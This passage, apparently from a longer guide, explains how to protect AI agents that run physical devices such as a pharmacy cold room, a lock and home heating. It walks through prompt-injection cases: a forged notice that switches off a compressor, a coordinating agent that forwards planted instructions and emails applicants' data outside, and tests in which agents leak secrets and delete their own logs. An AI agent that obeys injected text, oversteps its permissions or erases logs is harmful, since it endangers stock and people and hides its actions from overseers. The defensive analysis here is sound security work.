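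According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a similar system called FIDES offers an optional exception for values with only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they give an attacker little influence. The exception was off in FIDES's own tests. An owner should be careful with it, because in a cold room, one false "yes" about whether the compressor is leaking is enough to switch the compressor off.

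A better rule would require evidence the attacker doesn't control. For example, it could let the agent switch off a leaking compressor only when the pressure sensor also reports a loss of refrigerant.

### Limits that the agent can't change

A physical limit can prevent some harm even when the agent has been fooled. The owner could install a separate thermostat with its own probe, wired directly to the compressor. The thermostat starts the compressor whenever the room rises above 7 °C and stops it below 3 °C, whatever the agent commands. It has no network connection, so changing its settings requires a person in the room.

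If a forged notice makes the agent switch the compressor off at 5 °C, the room in the earlier example reaches 7 °C after about 43 minutes. The thermostat then restarts the compressor, 24 minutes before the stock would have passed 8 °C. The thermostat also protects against false sensor readings and a false forecast from the digital twin, as long as the attacker hasn't reached its probe.

Two more limits would help. The lock could accept the agent's commands to close but not to open, so that only a person with a key or a code could open it. The supplier's agent could be allowed to read the compressor's pressure and running time but not to send anything to the pharmacy's devices or agent. If it found a fault, the supplier would have to call the pharmacist.

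| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thermostat | The agent warming or freezing the stock | The agent holds the room just below 7 °C, or switches the compressor on and off until it wears out |
| Lock that the agent can only close | The agent letting a burglar in | The agent locks staff out when they need medicine quickly |
| Supplier's agent that can only read | Commands and false messages from a compromised supplier's agent | An attacker learns how the pharmacy uses the room, or the supplier passes on a false diagnosis by phone |

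Holding the room just below 7 °C breaks no limit, but if the power then fails, the stock passes 8 °C after about 24 minutes instead of 67. The owner could narrow the thermostat's range, though the agent would then have less freedom to save energy. A timer that keeps the compressor off for a few minutes after each stop would prevent rapid switching.

A fixed limit can also be wrong in an unusual situation. If the compressor really does leak, the thermostat will keep starting it, so the technician needs a switch on the machine that overrides the thermostat and that the agent cannot operate.

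### Separate networks and separate agents

These limits work only if every command is checked against them. If the agent can reach the compressor's control page directly, an attacker can make the agent skip the policy check. To prevent this, the owner can put the compressor and lock on a network that accepts commands only from the program that enforces the policy.

The owner can also split the work between an agent that reads email but can't access devices and another that controls the room but never reads email. This protects the controls only if the first agent can't pass an attacker's text to the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents followed their plans correctly. The coordinating agent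 then pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the main tests worked this way. The fix splits each request into instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. The data keeps a label showing where it came from. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but lowered performance on the equipment tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

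In the pharmacy, the email agent could send the other agent only a fault code and a date, so no text from an email would reach it.

### What four agent programs protect

Pirch and colleagues examined how much of this exists in four open-source agent programs. OpenClaw is the most popular. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each, posing either as someone allowed to message the agent or as the maker of a malicious add-on. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

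| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what tools run (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users and add-ons (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protection of the program, settings and passwords (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outgoing messages and web access (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

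IronClaw's score looks better partly because four of the attacks needed features it lacked, so they didn't apply to it. One attack didn't apply to Nanobot. Nanobot's sandbox, which confines the agent to part of the computer, stopped all five attacks in its row, but it is off by default and the researchers had to switch it on.

All four programs revealed one user's secret to another and sent messages to people who had never contacted the agent. If a pharmacist and a visiting technician both used one of these agents, the technician might be able to get it to reveal an alarm code the pharmacist had mentioned.

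These results come from an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that many of the attacks work whatever the model, which the IronClaw results support better than the OpenClaw results. However, they didn't adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so a persistent attacker might succeed with more than five. They used versions from spring 2026, and none of the attacks involved a physical device.

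### Asking the user

The agent can ask for the owner's approval before taking actions that the owner doesn't want to ban outright. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and tend to grant more access than necessary, as they do with mobile apps, and that malicious add-ons can exploit both tendencies.

In AgentDojo, Progent needed human approval for only 6% of its policy updates, a small burden for a short office task. At the same rate, an agent managing a pharmacy's cold room that updated its policy once a minute would ask the pharmacist for approval about 86 times a day. The real number should be much lower because a cold-room agent repeats the same few actions, but nobody seems to have measured it.

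Fixed limits reduce how often the agent has to ask for approval. It can choose a setpoint between 3 and 7 °C without asking, and it can't open the door even with approval. It might then need approval only for rare decisions, such as a long shutdown for repairs.

The policy program should write the request for human approval. If the agent writes it, an attacker's text can influence the wording, and a harmful command could appear as "Approve routine maintenance?" The program's request should state the exact command and the source of the reason for it: "Switch the compressor off until someone restarts it. Reason: an email from an unverified address." The person should answer through an app or a button that the agent can't operate. A person who believes the forged notice that fooled the agent will still approve the command.

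### Stopping without causing harm

The obvious response to a suspected attack is to switch the agent off. The devices then need a safe state, a condition they can stay in without the agent. For many machines the safe state is off, but a cold room has to keep cooling or its stock will spoil.

Heating in winter has the same problem. Suppose it is −10 °C outside and 20 °C in an empty house, and the house cools with a τ of 40 hours. With the heating off, it reaches 0 °C after

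40 × ln(30 ÷ 10) ≈ 44 hours

and water pipes near an outside wall may freeze sooner. A family away for a long weekend could come home to a flood. The safe state here is a simple thermostat that keeps the house a few degrees above freezing.

| Device | Safe state when the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Cold-room compressor | The separate thermostat controls it |
| Home heating | A thermostat keeps the house above freezing |
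| Outside door | Locked from outside, but always opens from inside by hand |

The devices should enter these states automatically if they lose contact with the agent, since an attacker may cut its connection straight after a harmful command. One way is to make commands expire. If every "off" command to the compressor ended after 20 minutes, long enough for the nightly defrost, the room would warm from 5 °C to only about 6 °C. The controller would also have to reject further "off" commands for a while, or a misled agent could keep the compressor off by repeating the command.

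A good safe state also makes false alarms less harmful. If stopping the agent only leaves a thermostat controlling the room's temperature, the pharmacist can stop it on a weak suspicion and lose little more than some energy savings. An attacker who triggers alarms to disable the agent also gains less.

### Recovering afterwards

Recovery starts with cancelling the agent's logins, because a stolen login keeps working after the agent stops. Someone then has to check the room's temperature and lock in person, because the agent's reports about them may be false even if it now seems to behave normally.

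The pharmacist also needs to know how long the stock was too warm. A thermometer that keeps its own record, out of the agent's reach, could show that the room spent ten minutes at 7 °C and the medicine is fine. Without that record, she may have to throw everything away. The agent's logs are a poor substitute because, in Pirch and colleagues' tests, an attacker could get three of the four programs to delete the contents of their logs. Pirch and colleagues recommend logs that the agent can't alter, stored in a way that reveals tampering.

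Before reconnecting the agent, the owner has to remove what misled it, such as the forged notice and any memories derived from it, and close the route it came through. Restoring an earlier copy of the software and memory is quicker than replacing spoiled medicine, which no backup can recover.
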